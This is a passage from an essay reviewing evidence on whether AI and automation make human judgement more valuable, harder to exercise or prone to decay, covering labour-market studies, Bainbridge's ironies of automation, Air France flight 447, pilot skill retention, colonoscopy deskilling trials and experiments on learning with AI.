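Imas adds that the number of tasks in a job affects whether firms try to automate it. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one task in a job with 19 others, it still has to pay someone to do the rest. If it spends the same amount to automate the last remaining task, it saves the whole salary. In the O-ring model, partial automation makes the person's remaining work more valuable, but by this reasoning it also brings the firm closer to the point where automating one more task would save the whole salary.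 Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants.

### Pay and jobs since ChatGPT

If AI has made people's judgement worth more to their employers, some of that value should eventually appear in their pay. In Denmark, researchers can check this by linking surveys about chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation they studied, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. People saved only about 3 per cent of their time, and little of that gain reached their wages.

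*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revised study, follows earnings to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT. It draws on a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and teachers. Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 per cent more than similar non-users, but they had done so before chatbots existed. After the launch, the two groups' earnings moved together, and the study rules out average effects above 2 per cent. The same was true of daily users and of people who reported saving over an hour a day.

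The survey did find that AI had created more work requiring human judgement. Among chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools, about 17 per cent had taken on new tasks because of them. About 35 per cent of all new AI-related tasks involved reviewing the quality of AI output or handling ethics and compliance. For instance, many teachers now try to detect homework written by AI. But workers with new tasks of this kind saw no gain in earnings either, at least in the occupations and years studied.

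Humlum and Vestergaard consider several explanations. Workers may overestimate how much chatbots help them, or accept the same pay because the tools make their work easier or more engaging. Inflexible pay is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the results were similar for teachers, whose unions negotiate pay centrally, and software developers, who negotiate their own. Earnings did grow 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other employed people. But the comparison group includes everyone who stayed in the same occupation, so part of the difference may be what people usually gain by changing jobs.

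In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. ScienceBlog's *AI Employment Squeeze Hits Young Workers The Hardest Now* reports that the 2025 version of the study put the relative decline for young workers at 13 per cent, concentrated where AI automates tasks rather than helping people with them. It also reports that wages had barely changed.

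These figures fit the idea that AI substitutes for what beginners know and complements experience. But they are weak evidence that experienced judgement has become worth more, because they show experienced workers keeping their jobs but no sign of higher pay. Chandar himself describes the findings as "correlations, not causal" in his slides *AI and Labor Market Trends* (2026).

Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations in Denmark, but it was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, so something other than AI may be behind it. Firms may instead have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, and comparing adopters with other firms would miss this. The Danish records also stop 18 months before the American ones, so they cannot show the effects of the much stronger systems released since.

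Other American studies have found conflicting results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites one that found higher employment in sectors more exposed to AI, and another that found less hiring of young workers right after ChatGPT's launch, though part of that trend may have begun earlier. Margondai and colleagues conclude that experiments show people's role shifting towards judgement and oversight, but that labour-market data barely show it yet. The Danish surveys suggest that one reason for the difference is that people can take on a lot of checking without a change in pay, hours or job title.

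### Keeping a job that a machine could do

Pay may also be a misleading measure of what has happened to a person's judgement. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who value both producing something useful and knowing that the result depends on them. A credible machine alternative weakens their sense that the result depends on them, even if the employer never installs it. A translator whose employer could switch to software may translate as well as before, but she knows that the client would get a similar text without her.

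Suppose a worker earns £30,000 and would give up £4,000 a year rather than lose the sense that her contribution matters. A convincing demonstration of a machine then halves that sense, a loss she values at £2,000 a year. If wages adjust fully, her employer has to pay her £32,000 to keep her. If they adjust only halfway, she earns £31,000 and bears the remaining £1,000 of the loss herself. In both cases her pay rises, though her judgement is worth no more to her employer than before.

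The higher wage also makes automation more likely. When her pay rises from £30,000 to £32,000, a machine that does the same work for £31,500 a year becomes the cheaper option. Gans points out that a developer can exploit this by demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it, since the demonstration makes human workers more expensive to keep. The developer may profit even if society as a whole is worse off.

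The model distinguishes between a machine's quality and its prominence. A better machine improves output, which may make up for the loss of meaning, but publicity alone only makes human work less rewarding. The model does not show how large these losses are in practice. They would be hard to find in payroll data, which would show only that the worker in the example kept her job and received a raise.

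## The argument that automation leaves people harder judgements

Even if automation makes human judgement more valuable, it may also make that judgement harder to exercise. Machines usually take the easy cases first, so the cases left to people are harder on average, as in the claims office, where the officers kept only the difficult claims. Bainbridge made the stronger claim that automation can make the same difficult task harder, because the easy work used to keep the operator ready for it.

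When a pump fails at a chemical plant, an operator who has been adjusting the plant all morning already knows how it has been behaving, while one who has watched a computer adjust it may have to work that out first. Researchers describe the second operator as out of the loop, meaning that they no longer follow what the system is doing and so respond slowly or make mistakes when they take over.

### Bainbridge's premises

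Bainbridge was writing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, for which investigators partly blamed operators' errors. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, recalls that managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for people to be taken out of such systems. Bainbridge thought that this would make the problem worse. Her argument has five premises:

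1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators an arbitrary collection of the rest.
2. Operators then mainly have to watch the automatic system, and take over or call for help when it goes wrong.
3. People cannot keep watching closely when almost nothing happens.
4. Operators who have not been controlling a process do not know enough about its current state to take over quickly.
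5. Operators cannot check decisions that a computer makes faster than they can and from more information.

She concluded that automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone already running the process.

For the third premise, Bainbridge relied on laboratory studies of vigilance, which she took to show that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but she pointed out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

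The fourth premise concerns operators' mental picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that people who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used this time to work out what would happen next and what they would do about it, rather than to memorise the readings. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this. They may also be out of practice, which is a separate problem that would remain even if they had been following the process closely.

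An operator mostly needs to check the process while monitoring it and to diagnose problems when taking over, so Bainbridge's argument has little bearing on value judgements. For example, a plant manager can decide how much lost production a safer temperature is worth without having followed the process all morning.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge did not recommend that engineers stop automating. What they should do depended on how quickly a process could become dangerous and how much it cost to stop:

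| Situation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can safely wait several minutes | Let the operator work out what is happening |
| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | Train operators to make well-practised responses that buy time |
| The process can fail within seconds | Provide a reliable automatic response, or do not build the plant if failure would be unacceptable |

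She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a developing fault, such as ice on an aircraft's wing, can hide it until it is too late to correct. If an operator has to check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. The employer would then lose some of the efficiency it bought the computer for.

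To keep operators ready, she suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least experience in ordinary work.

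### How well the premises hold

The first premise has weakened the most, because modern AI systems learn from examples to do tasks that no designer could specify as a set of rules. The tasks left to people now depend more on where the machine is unreliable, or on what employers and customers want a person to do. The rest of the argument does not depend on this premise, because the remaining tasks can still be an arbitrary collection.

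The claim that people cannot watch effectively is broadly right but too absolute. Airline pilots tested by Casner and Schooler made only three-quarters of their altitude callouts, on flights much shorter than half an hour. Monitoring at that level is useful if a second person or an alarm is also checking, but dangerous if the pilot is the only safeguard.

Some early experimental evidence supports the claim that controlling a process keeps people informed about it. Strauch describes a study by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. But some of the studies Bainbridge herself cited had mixed results. In one comparison, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Automation can leave people less informed about a process,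 but it can also relieve them when they have too much to do.

Another study she cited suggests when each effect will be stronger. Pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, and more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers argued that pilots did not have to think about the outside conditions because the autopilot dealt with them. In an aircraft emergency, the autopilot flew the aircraft while the pilots thought about the fault. Automation therefore seems more likely to impair judgement when it takes over the activity the person will later have to judge.

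Checking a computer aid can also take more work than the aid saves. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

### The lumberjack effect

Bainbridge's argument suggests a testable trade-off. As a machine does more of the work, results should improve while it functions properly, but people should cope worse when it fails. Psychologists call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Three of them had co-written a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

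| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| How demanding people found the work | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows show the predicted trade-off. The result for how demanding people found the work was not statistically significant and varied widely between experiments. The result for awareness was also weak, and it is hard to interpret. Some experiments measured awareness by asking people what the system was doing, while others used mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as a sign of poor awareness. The average therefore mixes what people knew with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

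The correlations should also be interpreted carefully because they come from rankings. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the degrees of automation in each experiment and ranked the results. They treated two results as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and performance is significantly better only with high automation. The degrees of automation rank 1, 2 and 3, and the results rank 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The researchers then calculated a measure called Kendall's tau, which compares the two orders pair by pair. It is +1 if they match completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Here two of the three pairs match and one is tied, which gives

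2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82

This method ignores how large an effect is. If an experiment has only two conditions, any significant difference scores +1 or −1, whether it is a delay of half a second or a complete loss of control. A difference that is not significant scores 0, even if the experiment was too small to detect a real effect. The averages therefore indicate which way performance tends to move, but not how much worse an operator will be at taking over.

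The researchers found a sharper pattern in six experiments that compared machines that only help people analyse information with machines that also help them choose the action. Moving from the first kind to the second had a correlation of +0.68 with performance while the automation worked and −0.90 with performance after it failed. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay better informed. This fits Bainbridge's argument well, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 figure is much less certain than it looks.

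*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) supports the same boundary with an experiment on a simulated combat task. A computer located and identified a target, and the pilot either kept the final decision to release the weapon or left that to the computer too. Pilots who kept the decision responded faster on a monitoring task. That suggests they stayed more alert, although responding quickly to a signal is very different from diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

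The meta-analysis found no safe middle level of automation. Each increase seemed to add some risk after a failure. It recommended that designers keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever their ability to take over is a serious concern.

### Professional operators

Most participants in these experiments were students who had learned the task shortly beforehand. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the results apply to professionals in complex workplaces. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In those four, more automation improved routine performance once, worsened it once and made no difference twice. The trade-off had hardly been tested on professionals, since only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a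 failure. It found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also have "lingering questions" about whether the ranking method can support conclusions about the effects of automation.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four earlier studies that used simulators of nuclear power station control rooms. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The operators had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant, so they should have been especially likely to lose track. The researchers searched performance scores, video, simulator logs and interviews for signs of this. They identified 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop and 127 in which they were not. After experts had examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline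 in performance was absent. But the study did not vary the degree of automation, so it cannot show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed a 1998 study and found a problem with the idea of a degree of automation. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from technical records, such as how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators took over by hand. They got different answers from different formulas and could justify almost any classification. Nobody can test a prediction about the difference between two situations without knowing which is more automated. This objection is serious for a plant with hundreds of automatic devices, but less so for an experiment that gives people three versions of the same system.

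The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how far a computer automated the operators' written procedures. In one, automation made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning's summary lists the participants as licensed operators, but most were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures. The study is therefore weaker evidence about professional crews than the summary suggests.

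The remaining study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), is the best test of the four because licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with four degrees of automation, including none. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction, though the overall difference only just reached statistical significance. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with a failure.

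Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, for five reasons:

- The computerised procedures never failed. The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close.
- The measure of awareness asked how important different readings were, but not what those readings currently showed.
- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.
- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference after a failure.
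- The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure.

The objection about the valve is the most important. If a computer that helps people handle faults keeps working, there is little reason to expect them to do it worse. But Bainbridge's operators also had to handle faults in the plant itself, so the result still bears on her argument. It suggests that automation need not make diagnosis harder if it keeps supporting the operator.

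There is also an inconsistency related to the objection about routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier table lists what appears to be the same experiment as showing no effect on routine performance, but Wickens and colleagues quote a statement in the published paper that routine performance was not measured. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues do not claim that the effect holds in complex workplaces but regard the question as open, which seems right on this evidence.

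David Kaber, who worked on four of the 18 experiments, takes a position between the two sides. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he accepts that the experiments are inconsistent and the models imprecise, but he would refine the models because designers find them useful and have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly is not useful, and that decades of refinement have not helped. They cite several airlines that tried ranking cockpit automation by level but gave it up because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and other features in many ways.

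Designers still see a use for levels of automation. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) propose them as part of a shared language for design teams. Levels may well be useful for this even if they predict performance poorly, because a team can use them to describe what a machine will do without assuming how well people will take over from it.

### Air France flight 447

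The crash of Air France flight 447 is a well-documented case of automation returning a difficult task to people without warning. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 31 May 2009, and all 228 people on board died. The BEA, the French investigation agency, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and that the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left for a scheduled rest a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots were at the controls.

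| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes control by hand and soon raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins to sound continuously, for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
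| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot at the controls mostly kept raising it. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall.

The pilots had to take over and fly by hand at high altitude, where there is little margin before a stall. The controls also responded differently from usual, because the computers had lost reliable airspeed readings and switched to a mode with more direct control of roll and no protection against stalling. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at that altitude.

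The other task was to diagnose the fault. The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but the messages shown to the crew listed only consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The autopilot did, with a visual signal and a loud warning, but the crew could not see why it had disconnected.

Both co-pilots noticed that the speed displays were wrong. The one not flying saw that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. Both had practised handling unreliable speed readings in a simulator some months earlier, but that exercise had not produced the same stream of messages. Neither called for the procedure they had practised, which would have given them safe settings for pitch and thrust.

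The stall warning then became misleading. It was designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the airflow angle as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the airflow readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by raising the nose, which silenced it.

The case fits Bainbridge's fourth premise better than her third. The pilots were still paying attention when the autopilot disconnected. The BEA found no signs that they were drowsy, and they had been discussing the weather and had changed course about two minutes earlier. But they had seconds to work out both how the aircraft was flying and what had gone wrong, and each task took attention from the other.

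A single accident cannot show that automation caused the misdiagnosis, because no one can rerun the flight with less automation to see whether the crew would have understood the stall. Blocked probes would also have confused a crew who had been flying by hand all along. The BEA identified many other contributing factors, including poor coordination between the co-pilots, gaps in training and the design of the warnings.

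The BEA had a partial comparison from 17 other events in similar conditions. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse. They rarely used the procedure for unreliable speeds, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what was happening. This suggests that the diagnosis was difficult for pilots in general. But earlier events of this kind had not taken the aircraft far from its intended path, which was one reason the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities thought the risk was under control. A crew could fail to diagnose the fault and still fly safely if they kept the aircraft steady.

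The BEA recommended regular training in flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. This resembles Bainbridge's advice about simulators and has the limitation she described. Pilots in a simulator usually know roughly which failure to expect, so the exercise does not reproduce the surprise of a real one.

Even if automation leaves people with harder judgements, it may still prevent more accidents than it causes. Suppose that crews flying by hand would face ten dangerous situations in a given number of flights and recover from nine, leaving one accident. Automation then prevents nine of the ten situations, but the crews are less prepared and recover from only half of those that remain. The average falls to 0.5 accidents, even though the crews' judgement fails five times as often when they need it. At that recovery rate, automation has to prevent more than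 eight of the ten situations to make flying safer. Accident investigations examine failed recoveries, so they can't show how many dangerous situations automation prevented.

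## Whether judgement lasts without practice

Crews who rarely have to recover an aircraft may do it badly because they lack practice. Bainbridge argued that people can recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and that they acquire it only by using it and seeing the results. If so, people who leave routine cases to a machine will gradually lose the ability to judge difficult ones. She also reported a concern that this problem was not yet visible in the first automated plants, because their operators had learned to control the process by hand. Later operators would never have that experience.

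Experts losing a skill and newcomers never learning it are separate problems, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. An experienced doctor who is out of practice may recover her skill within weeks, but a hospital whose new doctors never acquired the skill will eventually have nobody to teach it.

The argument also assumes that routine cases are practice for difficult ones, which is truer of some jobs than others. In the claims office, each of the ten officers used to settle 30 routine claims and 10 difficult ones a day. Once the machine takes the routine claims, each officer still settles 10 difficult ones, or would settle 20 if there were only five officers. They lose practice only to the extent that routine claims taught them what an ordinary claim looks like. Pilots, however, rarely face instrument failures, so most of their practice at reading instruments comes from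 ordinary flights, and automation now does much of that reading for them.

### What airline pilots retained

Pilots forget some skills much faster than others. In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become clearly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

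In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. They used a simulator to test 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each.

The pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills. When they flew an arrival without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer, they strayed from the assigned speed 7 times out of 48, compared with 4 out of 48 on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying without any of these aids.

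The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach by two nautical miles or more, three descended below the minimum height, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot avoided all such errors. The pilots usually went wrong because they did not keep checking where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

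Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Pilots who noticed | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags behind | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their height |
| Heading indicator is wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
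| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France flight 447. Nearly every pilot eventually diagnosed it, but half set off the stall warning at least four times.

These results show that the pilots were weak at navigation and diagnosis, but not that they had become weaker, because nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers. A decline is most plausible for navigation, since all 16 had trained in it thoroughly and none still practised it with the old equipment. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. This may mean that following the automation closely preserves the skill, but inattentive pilots would probably make more errors in any test.

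### Colonoscopy with and without AI

One comparison over time comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics measure doctors' performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. In these unaided examinations, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4 per cent) in the three months before the system's introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after. The 95 per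 cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Critics objected that the two groups of patients differed. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall in detection rate remained after adjustment for age and sex, so these two differences do not explain it.

A more serious objection is that doctors' workload increased. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or had less time. The study has no data on withdrawal times (how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel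 as they drew the camera out), so it cannot show whether this happened.

The results with AI fit Osmani's explanation. Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, no more than they had found before they had it. If dependence on AI were the only change, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect from the same figures that doctors in the unaided groups of earlier trials had also grown used to AI, which would have made it look more useful than it is.

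Margondai and colleagues add that the study's other measures did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20 per cent, almost the same proportion as the main measure. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but doctors found too few for the study to rule out a fall of nearly half.

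The study had only 19 doctors, so a few could also account for much of the result. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women so much more. Doctors who happened to have an unusually good three months beforehand would have tended to do worse afterwards anyway.

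In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have reallocated their skill. A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths might concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. That would be a sensible response to a reliable machine, but a doctor should go back to searching for growths when the machine is off. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for proper trials.

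### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial that tested the hypothesis. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, some done before they had AI, some while they used it and some after it was removed. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

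| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier level (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), whereas the Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma had fallen to 0.69 times their earlier level. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

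Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have searched less carefully without it because they were in the habit of relying on it, rather than because they had lost skill. That habit would wear off once AI was gone. However, most of the Norwegian doctors did dozens of examinations after AI was removed, and they could have regained a lost skill during them. The experienced ones also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

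A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), counts against the idea that switching between aided and unaided work is itself harmful. A hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. But the ordinary experience doctors gained over those three years could have hidden a small loss of skill.

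None of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for long periods, and only the Polish one found a decline. Lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is therefore possible, but the evidence for it is weak. Spotting a growth is also a narrow test of judgement, because it is closer to what economists call prediction than to diagnosing an unfamiliar case.

### Calculators and ageing

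Some evidence on older tools suggests that using them does not weaken people's thinking. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of classroom studies which found that calculators improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. The researchers describe a "technological reserve", in contrast to the popular fear of "digital dementia".

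Both findings count against the general claim that people's minds weaken when they hand mental work to machines, but neither concerns professional judgement. Pupils who use calculators usually have teachers who make sure they also learn to do sums by hand. The ageing studies measured impairment, not whether people kept a particular skill. An accountant could have an excellent memory at 80 and still have forgotten how to spot a false invoice. Older people may also stop using technology because their minds are failing.

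Margondai and colleagues hypothesise that generative AI may also differ from earlier tools because it composes the reasoning, whereas a calculator only carries out a step that somebody has chosen. The best way to test this is to see what people can do after they have learned with AI.

### How newcomers learn

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments in which people practised with AI and later took a test without it. Their scores varied widely compared with those of people who had practised without AI.

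| Learners | Help during practice | Score in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 school pupils, mathematics | Ordinary chatbot | 17 per cent lower |
| The same trial | Chatbot that gave only hints | No detectable difference |
| Software engineers, unfamiliar programming library | AI assistant | 17 per cent lower |
| 211 undergraduates, unfamiliar topic | AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
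| 120 people, surprise test after 45 days | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower |

The trial in schools is the most informative because the researchers assigned the kind of help at random. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group while practising, but worse than the control group in the exam. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints did 127 per cent better while practising and about as well as the control group in the exam. Practice results therefore did not show how much pupils had learned.

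The exception is the undergraduates in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), who studied a topic and wrote an essay under supervision. The gain faded among students who had AI write for them, and a week later a smaller gain remained only among those who had used it as a tutor. The students chose how to use AI, so those who used it as a tutor may have been more motivated to begin with.

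Learners may not always need to struggle. A team including Goldstein, Ungar and Duckworth (2025) found that people who practised writing with AI improved more on a test the next day than people who practised without it, even though they put in less effort. The team suggests that AI may teach by example. This probably works better for writing, where learners can see what makes the finished text good, than for problems where the answer doesn't show how to reach it.

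In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and some of them could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12. Those people lost the help without warning for the last three problems. They did worse on these than people who had worked alone throughout, and gave up more readily. The last three problems came immediately after the assisted ones, so the results may reflect annoyance at losing the help as much as a failure to learn.

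In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and their earlier results with AI had made them look more capable than they were alone. An employer who judges trainees by their AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate what they can do without it.

There are signs of the problem outside experiments too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a mathematics learning platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve and remembered less in supervised tests.

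Few of these experiments come close to testing professional judgement. The closest is the one with software engineers. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that engineers who learned with AI were worse at reading code and finding faults in it, especially if they had used AI passively. Engineers need both abilities to check code that AI has written. But the test covered only one unfamiliar library, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that none of the experiments it reviewed could substitute for a delayed test of how well people check AI output.

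In a workplace, the machine may also take over a beginner's task completely, so the beginner never practises it, even with help. Fan points to economic models in which automating entry-level work keeps juniors from learning skills that can't be taught from a manual. A law firm whose software reads all the documents may save money for years, then find that its new partners never learned to recognise a suspicious contract. A firm has little reason to prevent this if it expects to hire experienced lawyers from its rivals, but those rivals may be planning to do the same.

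Beginners who use AI while still doing the task themselves seem to fare better. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors were no worse at finding polyps after AI was removed, though by then they had also gained over a year of ordinary experience. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. The sample is very small, but the result is plausible, because a trainee still has to steer the camera and search the bowel while the system points out growths she might have missed. Fan describes a larger trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while AI assessed their attempts. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures.

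### Unaided work, simulators and hints

Regular unaided work is the obvious way for experts to keep their skill, but there is little evidence that it works. Bainbridge wanted operators to control the process by hand in each shift, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with AI switched off. The Polish doctors did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI in the later period, so if they did lose skill, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

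Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but recent practice had no detectable effect on how well the pilots flew an arrival or approach by hand. A study of 16 people could easily miss a modest benefit. Unaided work can also preserve only the skills it uses, and pilots who fly by hand while a computer shows them the route are not practising navigation, their weakest skill.

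Simulators let people practise situations that rarely arise in ordinary work. Casner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that computer-based simulators might help maintain cognitive flying skills. In their own study, however, the seven pilots who said their airline's regular training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others on any of the three faults. The researchers suspect that this training covers only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge saw the same limitation in simulators.

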